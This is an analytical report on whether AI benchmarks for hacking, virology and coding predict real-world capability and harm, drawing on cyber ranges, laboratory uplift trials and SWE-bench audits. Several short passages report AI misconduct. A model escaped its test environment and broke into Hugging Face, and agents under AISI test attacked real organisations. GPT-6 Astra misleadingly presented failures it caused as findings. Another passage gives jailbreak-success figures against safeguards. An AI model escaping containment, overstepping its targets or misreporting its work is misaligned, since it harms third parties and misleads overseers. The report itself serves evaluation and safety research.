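| 2% | 28% | 49% |
| 5% | 4% | 16% |

Without defenders, both models succeed every time and differ only in cost. At a 2% chance of removal, one succeeds almost twice as often as the other. Models that both score 100% on an undefended range can therefore perform very differently against a working security team.

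### Which stages of an attack the tests cover

Rodriguez and colleagues wanted to see which parts of an attack existing tests miss. They drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued, and compared them with the cyberattack chain, a standard seven-stage description of an attack. They then worked with outside organisations to build 50 new challenges, 32 distinct and 18 variants.

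| Stage | Example of what attackers used AI for | Distinct challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researching a target's systems and staff | 5 |
| Weaponisation | Help with malicious scripts | 4 |
| Delivery | More persuasive fraudulent emails | 4 |
| Exploitation | Researching known weaknesses | 8 |
| Installation | Getting an add-on installed unnoticed | 3 |
| Command and control | Looking up administrative commands | 4 |
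| Actions on objectives | Finding sensitive documents in large collections | 4 |

Much of the work in real attacks is ordinary office work. Scores on an exploit development benchmark could stay at zero while AI was helping criminals write better emails. Rodriguez and colleagues found that existing tests focused mostly on exploiting flaws and often left out evasion, hiding malicious code and keeping access once inside.

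The catalogue includes only attempts that Google noticed, so it probably underrepresents careful attackers and those who run open models on their own machines. It also dates from early 2025 or earlier, when models could do much less, so it is better evidence of what the tests were missing than of what attackers will do with stronger models.

The new challenges were still capture-the-flag tasks, with a limit of 30 commands each. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 12 of the 50, including 4 of the 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. The team concluded that the model could neither carry out a complete attack nor help much with a serious one. Testing each stage of an attack separately doesn't show whether a model can complete them all in order.

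Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger is AI making expensive stages of an attack much cheaper. How much this matters depends on the attacker, which a benchmark score doesn't take into account. If exploit development accounts for 30% of an expert group's costs, making it ten times cheaper reduces the total by only 27%. But the same improvement in AI might allow a group with no exploit developer to attempt the attack for the first time.

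### The same models on more realistic tests

Claude Mythos Preview has results at several levels of realism:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Cybench puzzles | 100% on 35 tasks |
| AISI's six longest single tasks | Success on every attempt |
| "The Last Ones", a company network | 6 of 10 attempts |
| "Cooling Tower", an industrial control system | 3 of 10 attempts |
| CyScenarioBench, multi-stage attacks | 29% of runs |

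Length alone doesn't explain the drop, because AISI's longest single task would take an expert nearly as long as "The Last Ones", and the model had a far larger token budget on the ranges. The ranges add the need to combine different skills across several machines and keep to a plan. According to The Decoder, AISI can't tell whether a model that fails on the ranges lacks hacking skill or loses track during a long attack.

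Ten attempts are too few to rank the harder tests. A result of 6 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate from 26% to 88%, and 3 out of 10 with a rate from 7% to 65%. But the difference between near-perfect scores on single tasks and 29% on complete scenarios is too large to be due to chance.

Both AISI ranges were also easier than most real targets. AISI describes them as small, undefended networks where the attacker already has initial access. The scores therefore don't measure whether an AI system can break in from outside or avoid a security team.

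*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, which developed CyScenarioBench, compares two OpenAI models on three kinds of test: short tasks on single skills, the multi-stage scenarios, and FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current commercial software and hardware. The FrontierCyber products contain no planted flaws, so the model may have to find a new one.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
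|---|---|---|
| Short tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | 34 of 226 (15%) | 86 of 226 (38%) |

The short tasks had little room to show improvement, so someone who looked only at those would have badly underestimated the difference between the models. In this case, the simulated attacks in CyScenarioBench were much more informative and would have been a good guide to progress on real products. Astra's log-odds of success on CyScenarioBench were 1.36 higher than Sol's. Adding 1.36 to Sol's log-odds on FrontierCyber predicts 41% for Astra, close to the actual 38%.

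It would have been a very poor guide to evasion, where the same calculation predicts a score of 80% for Astra. Astra scored 52%, almost the same as Sol. There were only 22 short tasks across the three areas, so a few evasion tasks could have produced this result. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that other tests neglect skills such as avoiding detection, and a forecaster shouldn't assume that this skill improves along with the rest.

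Irregular sorted the FrontierCyber challenges by how hard it expected them to be. Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones, while Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any in the top category, Elite. The expert ratings identified the hardest challenges but otherwise did not reliably predict which ones a model would solve.

A test can also become less realistic as the software flaws it uses get older. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the public version of ExploitBench. According to the software company Anaconda, Astra scored about 39% on an internal version built from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra may have seen discussions of the older flaws in training. But the newer flaws may be harder, and Astra scored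 39% with a budget of only about 75,000 output tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11% on the newer flaws with nearly twice that budget, so Astra's lead over Sol doesn't depend on the public test.

### A hardened network with nobody watching

AISI's Zero Energy range is closer to a well-run company network than the easier range, "The Last Ones". GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed "The Last Ones" but failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so a forecast based on the easier range would have overestimated it. A forecast based on Sol's failures would then have underestimated GPT-6 Astra, which succeeded in every Zero Energy run that finished.

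All but one Astra run finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the other, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI noted that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

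Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team to respond to an attack, so it can't show whether the models would have avoided detection, kept their access or done real damage on a live network. Even GPT-6.2 Astra, the faster of the two, usually needed many hours, which would give a team watching its systems around the clock a reasonable chance to notice the attack.

A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. The next version of the range will separately test attacks from outside the network and from an existing foothold. Thesis9 also points out that the simulated network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users. The models therefore had fewer ways to break in, but also less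 to search.

AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do. That is fair for their technical ability, since the models had no internet access and AISI didn't try to find the limit of their performance. But the models might do worse against a company with an alert security team.

Irregular reported that Astra couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with AISI's result. The two organisations were probably testing different things. A network can have a mistake in any of its settings or in how its parts fit together, and an attacker needs to find only one workable route. In FrontierCyber, the objective is fixed and the attacker has to defeat one particular product, which experts may have scrutinised for years. "Hardened" can therefore describe targets of very different difficulty, which matters for OpenAI's Critical threshold because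 it refers to well-protected systems. AISI considered its results evidence that the Astra models meet one part of that threshold, the ability to devise and carry out a new attack from a high-level goal.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Evidence from real software shows a large advance in developing exploits more clearly than in discovering vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could often turn a flaw into an exploit that ran an attacker's code, even with very little information about the flaw, while earlier models rarely could. In later tests by Irregular, GPT-6 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a widely used database, a browser component and an up-to-date mobile device. Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections, so the browser exploit alone would not have compromised an ordinary user's browser.

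The most striking evidence on the discovery of flaws comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to secure their own software. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded in the standard public list. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026, when the project began, and 262% above it in May. Because organisations often take time to record a flaw after finding it, the full increase was probably larger.

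But spending on the search also rose sharply. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and OpenAI funded a similar programme called Daybreak. The May count was 3.6 times the baseline, so if spending also rose 3.6-fold, Mythos Preview found no more flaws per dollar than what came before. If spending rose tenfold, it found only about a third as many per dollar, perhaps because the easy ones had already been found. Nobody has published the spending figures needed to separate the effects of a better model and a bigger search.

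Companies in the project gave mostly favourable accounts. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that the latest models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of the company's testing in under three weeks. These accounts are useful because they concern real code, but few compare Mythos Preview with an older model given the same budget.

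A test on curl comes closer to that comparison. curl is a widely used library for transferring data and one of the most heavily audited pieces of software in the world. Its maintainers had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and reported four other problems that turned out not to be flaws. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more, or more advanced, problems than the earlier tools had.

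This result shows that a benchmark score is a poor guide to what a model will find in a well-kept codebase. It is weaker evidence about the model's ability, because even a perfect model would have found only one flaw if earlier tools had left only one. The startup AISLE claims that small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview, which also suggests that tools were already good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview. But recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large codebase without being told where to look.

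Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main advantage in finding flaws may be that it raises fewer false alarms and rates severity more accurately. It can often check a suspected flaw by writing an exploit for it. If an expert needs an hour to check each report, confirming one real flaw takes an average of ten hours when one report in ten is real, and two hours when one in two is. An improvement like that could have a large effect on a software company even if the model can't find any more flaws than before.

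AISI reports trying a similar exercise on its own systems. Over two weeks, its staff and several leading models searched a test copy of its research platform and found a previously unknown error that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This confirms that models can help find real weaknesses in a defended cloud system. But the staff knew the system and worked alongside the models, so an outsider might have had much more trouble.

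### When a test makes AI look weaker than it is

In 2025 the research organisation RAND gave people hacking puzzles and up to eight hours to work on them. Using the best chatbots available that August made no statistically significant difference to how well people did. Even participants with some security background almost never solved the harder puzzles.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models run commands themselves. It solved each puzzle in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the researchers stepped in only when a process got stuck.

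RAND concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. That is plausible, but the researchers ran the agent themselves rather than giving it to a new group of novices. They also both used newer models and let those models act directly, so separating the two effects would require running the 2025 models as agents or the 2026 models as chatbots. In one case, a model also saved time and money by building on progress that a different model had left on the target.

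The 2025 study may have been accurate about people using chatbots but still a poor guide to April 2026, because by then users had a better tool than the one RAND first tested. A forecast based on an uplift study therefore has to allow for changes in how people use AI as well as for better models.

Specialists may also get much more out of a model than a standard test does. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says its agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. The company had added training and human expertise. A saturated benchmark can't measure how much more such a system can do. Slater also thinks existing tests are very far from measuring whether AI can do something dangerous in a real environment.

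AISI tests models with their hacking safeguards off, which is right for measuring ability but overstates what an ordinary user will get. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, a user who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. But OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky, so repeated attempts may get a user noticed. These measures don't protect against someone who has downloaded an open-weight model of similar ability.

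### Intrusions into real systems

By late 2026, AI agents had broken into real systems in several documented cases, some of them during tests. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that works on cyber operations for the US government, lists three. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that AI had carried out almost entirely. In July 2026, an OpenAI model found new flaws, escaped its test environment and then broke into Hugging Face. In August, suspected Chinese state actors reportedly used autonomous AI against several government bodies in an Asian country.

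In a separate incident on 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents under test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. The instructions had identified three connected simulated networks as the agents' targets. OpenAI reports 19 events in total, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 involving another company's models.

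AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. After the incident, it paused its riskiest hacking tests, then resumed most of its testing around the end of September with tighter controls, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Testers face a trade-off because the features that make a test realistic also make an escape more harmful. Zero Energy ran without internet access, which made it safer for outsiders but less like a real attack.

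Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests. In most cases they used basic means, such as exposed passwords or keys, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. Exploit benchmarks don't measure how well a model uses such means. A model with a mediocre exploit score could still get into a badly run network, so a forecast based on that score may give too late a date for the first real intrusions.

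These cases show that AI can break into some real systems without step-by-step human direction, but not how often it would succeed, because nobody has counted all the systems that agents tried and failed to enter. The Hugging Face and AISI cases also began inside testing organisations, with more computing power and fewer safeguards than most criminals would have.

### From benchmark scores to expected damage

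A team led by SaferAI, a research organisation, has tried to connect benchmark scores to harm directly. An early pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), asked security experts to turn Cybench results into the probability that someone would succeed in creating malware. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the idea that December to nine kinds of attack. For each, they calculated

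expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

They estimated the chance of success by dividing the attack into steps. They first used threat reports and past cases to set values for a world with little or no AI. Experts then estimated how each value would change if attackers had AI that could solve particular tasks from Cybench or BountyBench, a benchmark built from flaws that people had been paid for finding. Each estimate came with a range, so they drew random values from the ranges many times to get a range for the total.

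In an invented example of the method, 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $500,000 of damage, for a total of $50 million. If AI raises all four values by 25%, the total rises to about $122 million, and if it raises them by 50%, to about $253 million. Experts who disagree only moderately about each value will therefore differ by a factor of about two in their estimates of the damage.

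In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of 2025 raised the estimated damage above the baseline. The estimates rose significantly further for AI that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. No single value accounted for most of the increase.

The weakest step is inferring how attackers will behave from a solved puzzle. A Cybench result gives some evidence about whether an attack will work, but very little about how many people will attack or how much damage they will do. The experts' estimates of the numbers of attackers and attempts and of the damage varied much more than their estimates of the chances of success. Their estimates also varied more for harder benchmark tasks, which matter most for forecasting stronger models.

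Only nine experts took part, and they estimated the effects of AI for one of the nine scenarios. For the others, the team had language models play the experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. In the scenario with both kinds of estimate, the language models produced similar chances of success but often much lower figures for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. They also produced narrower ranges, and their estimates of total risk fell further below the human ones as the tasks got harder. The estimates for the other eight scenarios may therefore understate both the risk and the uncertainty. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and consider them mainly useful for showing experts exactly where they disagree.

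The obvious test is whether damage rises as predicted. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that there is little data on harm from AI to check the estimates against. They suggest that reviewers should re-examine a risk model if it predicts ten times the damage but annual figures show no effect.

Models saturated Cybench in February 2026, but Martin reported in September that nobody had yet observed a rise in attacks comparable to the record rate at which software makers were issuing repairs. The estimates could still be right, because they also depend on BountyBench scores, companies had restricted their strongest models, and victims may not discover a quiet intrusion for months. But the link between scores and damage may not be fixed, since a higher score need not lead to more successful attacks if defenders use the same models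 to repair their software first. The NCSC nevertheless expects AI-enabled attacks to grow, because attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can.

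## Cases from biology and software engineering where scores misled

Biology and software engineering offer better evidence than hacking does on how far a good score can be from success at the real task. Researchers have run a randomised trial of AI help in a working biology laboratory, and maintainers of widely used programs have reviewed AI-written code that had passed a benchmark's tests.

### From virology questions to the laboratory

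The Virology Capabilities Test covers how to carry out laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Its topics have some potential for misuse, but the questions exclude explicitly hazardous material. Experts scored only 21.1% on the 107 of its 279 questions that don't need images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

The experts scored low partly because of the scoring rule. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Someone with an independent 80% chance of judging each statement correctly would get a seven-statement question right 21% of the time. With a 90% chance, that rises to 48%. A model that misjudges half as many statements as a specialist can therefore score more than twice as high.

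In 2025 the leading reasoning model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from their own specialities, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The paper also tested whether AI could pass this knowledge on to novices. On the virology test, novices averaged 27.7% with AI and 5.1% with only the internet, while experts without AI averaged 22.2%. Across eight sets of written and computer-based tasks, AI multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval, 2.63 to 6.87), raising accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. But only ten people answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Models working alone often outscored the novices using them.

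*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs help novices do real laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks, which together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI beforehand, but received no protocol or instructions on which materials to choose. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

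The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval: 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |

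AI made no significant difference to the main outcome, but the AI group did better on most of the other measures. It succeeded more often on four of the five tasks and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers designed that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the outcomes they registered in advance.

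The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for the DNA task they often suggested the wrong sequences and reagents, which a specialist might have noticed but a novice often couldn't. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching. Poor use of the models may also have contributed, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

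### What the null result can show

The trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect. The researchers calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance would have required more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as the trial had.

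The researchers had planned for much higher success rates. In a survey, outside experts and superforecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. They overestimated both how many novices would succeed and how much AI would help.

The result is still informative about the models of mid-2025. Both studies offered participants o3, Claude Opus 4 and models from the Gemini 2.5 series. Those models greatly improved novices' answers to written questions, but any improvement in their laboratory work was much smaller or too uncertain to detect. Anyone who had used the virology scores to predict how well novices would do in the laboratory would have greatly overestimated them.

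The trial gives much weaker evidence about later models. GPT-5 became available to participants only six weeks into the eight-week trial, and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, partly because newer tools make fewer errors with DNA sequences. Participants were also given a laboratory and materials, and did the work as separate tasks, so the trial doesn't show whether anyone could complete a whole project. No comparable laboratory trial with the models of 2026 appears to have been published, so it is unclear whether the gap has closed.

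### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

In software engineering, the benchmark itself turned out to be faulty. SWE-bench Verified gives a model the code of an open-source Python program and a description of a reported problem. The model changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. To build the benchmark in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500.

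Scores rose quickly at first, then slowed, going from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, reports an investigation into whether the models or the tasks were responsible. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers checked each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

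- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required one particular implementation and rejected other correct ones. One test would fail unless the model gave a new function a name that the problem description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI didn't check the problems that o3 solved easily. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%.

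The models' training data also appears to have included some of the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about what they had memorized. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of OpenAI's own runs, GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned a setting that the hidden tests required but the description omitted, apparently because the model had memorized the program's release notes.

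Later scores fit this explanation. Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% that April, so it must have passed at least 51 of the 82 faulty problems. If all 82 had been impossible, no model could have scored above about 84%. The model may have remembered the answers or guessed what the tests required, and some of the faults may have been less serious than the reviewers thought. OpenAI didn't estimate how many points memory adds to a typical score, so nobody can correct a score by subtracting them.

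Overly strict tests lower scores and can make progress seem to stall, while memorised answers raise scores. When a benchmark has both faults, a forecaster may see scores follow a smooth curve that has little to do with programming ability.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported a similar audit and withdrew the recommendation. AI agents working with a human researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. Some of those tasks had tests that accepted incomplete repairs. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. A model can therefore score above 70% on a benchmark where 30% of the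 tasks are broken, so a forecaster can't correct for the broken tasks just by assuming a lower maximum score.

### Code that passes the tests

Even a sound test may check less than users need. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three programs in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who had written them. The changes came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the main comparison, METR sent the maintainers only changes that had passed the automated tests and counted the rest as failures.

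Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this correction, acceptance rates were still 24 percentage points below the automated scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been good enough to merge.

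Maintainers rejected some changes because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and others because they broke another part of the program or didn't fix the problem. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many more changes passed the tests, but the acceptance rate barely rose because maintainers rejected much of the new code for poor quality.

If an automated score of 70% always meant an acceptance rate of 46%, a forecaster could correct for the gap by subtracting 24 points. But METR found some evidence that the gap was growing by 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When it counted only models that had been the best at their release, the estimate fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. A forecaster therefore has good evidence that the scores are too high, but lacks good evidence about how fast the correction should change.

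METR doesn't think the results show a fundamental limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise a change after review. Better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The maintainers also reviewed old problems without their usual automated checks. So the study measures how much a benchmark score overstates the usefulness of a first draft, and the gap may be smaller when someone works with the model.

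### When level models do unequal work

Epoch AI has compared its general capability index with how well AI models do its own staff's work. In the October 2026 version of the test, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *Epoch Brief*, October 2026). Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to one another. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average.

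*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a score of 65% still means a failed task, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The models may also have met mainly the easier requirements. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A checklist might still give it credit for running the experiment and writing up a result, even though the result would mislead anyone who relied on it.

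*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, though the two were roughly level at the top of the index. None of the six models in that round met Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and accept their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

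Part of the explanation may be that a single index combines different abilities. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a score of 164. On software benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 leads with 167 to Astra's 164. But the two models did equally well on Epoch AI's own work in October, so their software scores wouldn't have predicted that result either.

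The 17-point gap is also uncertain because the test has only 11 tasks. If one model's lead over another varied by about 30 points from task to task, its average lead would have a standard error of about 9 points. And the tasks come from one organisation, whose staff decide what counts as good work.

The average is also a poor measure of progress over time. Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the test difficult, but it lowers the average and can hide improvement.

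### Which problems carry over to hacking

Scores misled in these cases because models had seen the answers, graders checked less than users needed, the work required practical skills that are hard to learn from text, or people didn't get the models to perform at their best. Hacking tests are much more prone to some of these problems than to others.

Memorised answers can seriously distort benchmark scores. Competition puzzles often have published solutions, and benchmarks such as CyberGym use flaws that developers have already fixed publicly. As a test gets older, more of its answers enter training data, which can make hacking ability seem to grow faster than it does. Testers can check for this by comparing a model's results on flaws disclosed before and after its training data ends, as Anaconda's test of GPT-6 Astra roughly did. Private cyber ranges are less prone to memorisation, but outsiders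 can't inspect them for faults.

Graders are a smaller problem when a test measures only whether an attack gained access. Reading a newly generated secret string shows that the model got in. Many of the maintainers' objections don't apply, because an attacker doesn't care whether the code is tidy. But graders usually don't check whether a defender would have noticed the attack, and strict or vague tasks can still make a model seem less capable than it is.

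The lack of practical skill matters least for hacking. A biology novice has to handle cells and equipment, whereas an AI agent can run commands itself. Some attacks require entering a building, but most of the work in hacking tests happens on computers. The laboratory trial is therefore weak evidence that high hacking scores will not lead to real attacks.

Hacking scores can understate an AI's ability when the test depends on people using it. Participants in a RAND study gained little from chatbots in 2025, but an AI agent later solved the same puzzles with almost no human help.

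### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Trials with people are slow, and new models can arrive before the results do. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose using past trials to predict how much a new model would help someone do harm. They define uplift, U, as people's performance with AI divided by their performance without it. A value of 1 means that AI makes no difference, and 5 means that people do five times as well. They would then fit a formula of this kind:

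U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Each B is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is an estimate of how much uplift changes when that score rises by one point. For hacking, the benchmarks might include general programming and exploit writing. A developer could put a new model's scores into the formula within days, then run a human trial only as an occasional check or when the predicted uplift passed a chosen limit. This would also show which benchmarks are good early signs of harm.

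The obstacle is the lack of trials. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of people using AI for harmful tasks. Only one makes its data public, and only one concerns hacking. Meta ran the hacking study with 62 of its own staff and found no significant effect. That study and three others give no figure for uplift. The other five provide nine values of U, all for biological tasks. Nine values are enough to estimate one or two coefficients roughly, but not a separate effect for each of many benchmarks. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the rest, so these effects would be hard to separate even with more data.

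The existing uplift values also vary for the same model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears three times, with uplifts of 2.1, 1.5 and 1.32, and Claude Opus 4 appears twice, with 2.5 and 1.82. A model's benchmark scores don't change between trials, so the formula would predict the same uplift each time. The differences come from the tasks, the participants and chance, none of which the formula includes.

The two biology studies from February 2026 make this problem much clearer. On the virology questions, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without, an uplift of 5.4. On the core laboratory tasks, the uplift was 0.79. Participants in both studies had access to several of the same models, so benchmark scores can't explain the difference. Each kind of task would need its own formula and its own series of trials with several generations of models.

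Dividing one success rate by another also makes uplift very unstable when few people succeed. If two more people in the laboratory's AI group had finished, the uplift would have risen from 0.79 to 1.18, turning an apparent harm into an apparent benefit. If nobody succeeds without AI but someone succeeds with it, uplift is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a warning that AI has given people a new ability, but an ordinary regression can't include an infinite value. Using the difference between the success rates instead would avoid infinite values.

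Saturation would also limit the formula. Once a model scores close to 100% on every benchmark in the formula, the predicted uplift can hardly rise any further, even if the next model is much more dangerous. The formula would then need harder benchmarks, and developers would have to run them on all the models from the earlier trials.

Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest testing whether results on a safe stand-in task predict results on the dangerous one. They suggest a minimum correlation of 0.25, which is low for deciding whether to release a model, because at that level the stand-in would account for only about 6% of the variation in results on the dangerous task.

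The proposal is most promising for estimating uplift from a minor update, using repeated trials of the same task with similar participants. It is much less suitable for predicting a large jump. In the available human trials on hacking, people used older models as assistants, and most of the results were null. A formula fitted to those results would predict little uplift at almost any benchmark score, including the scores of agents that can already solve RAND's puzzles by themselves.
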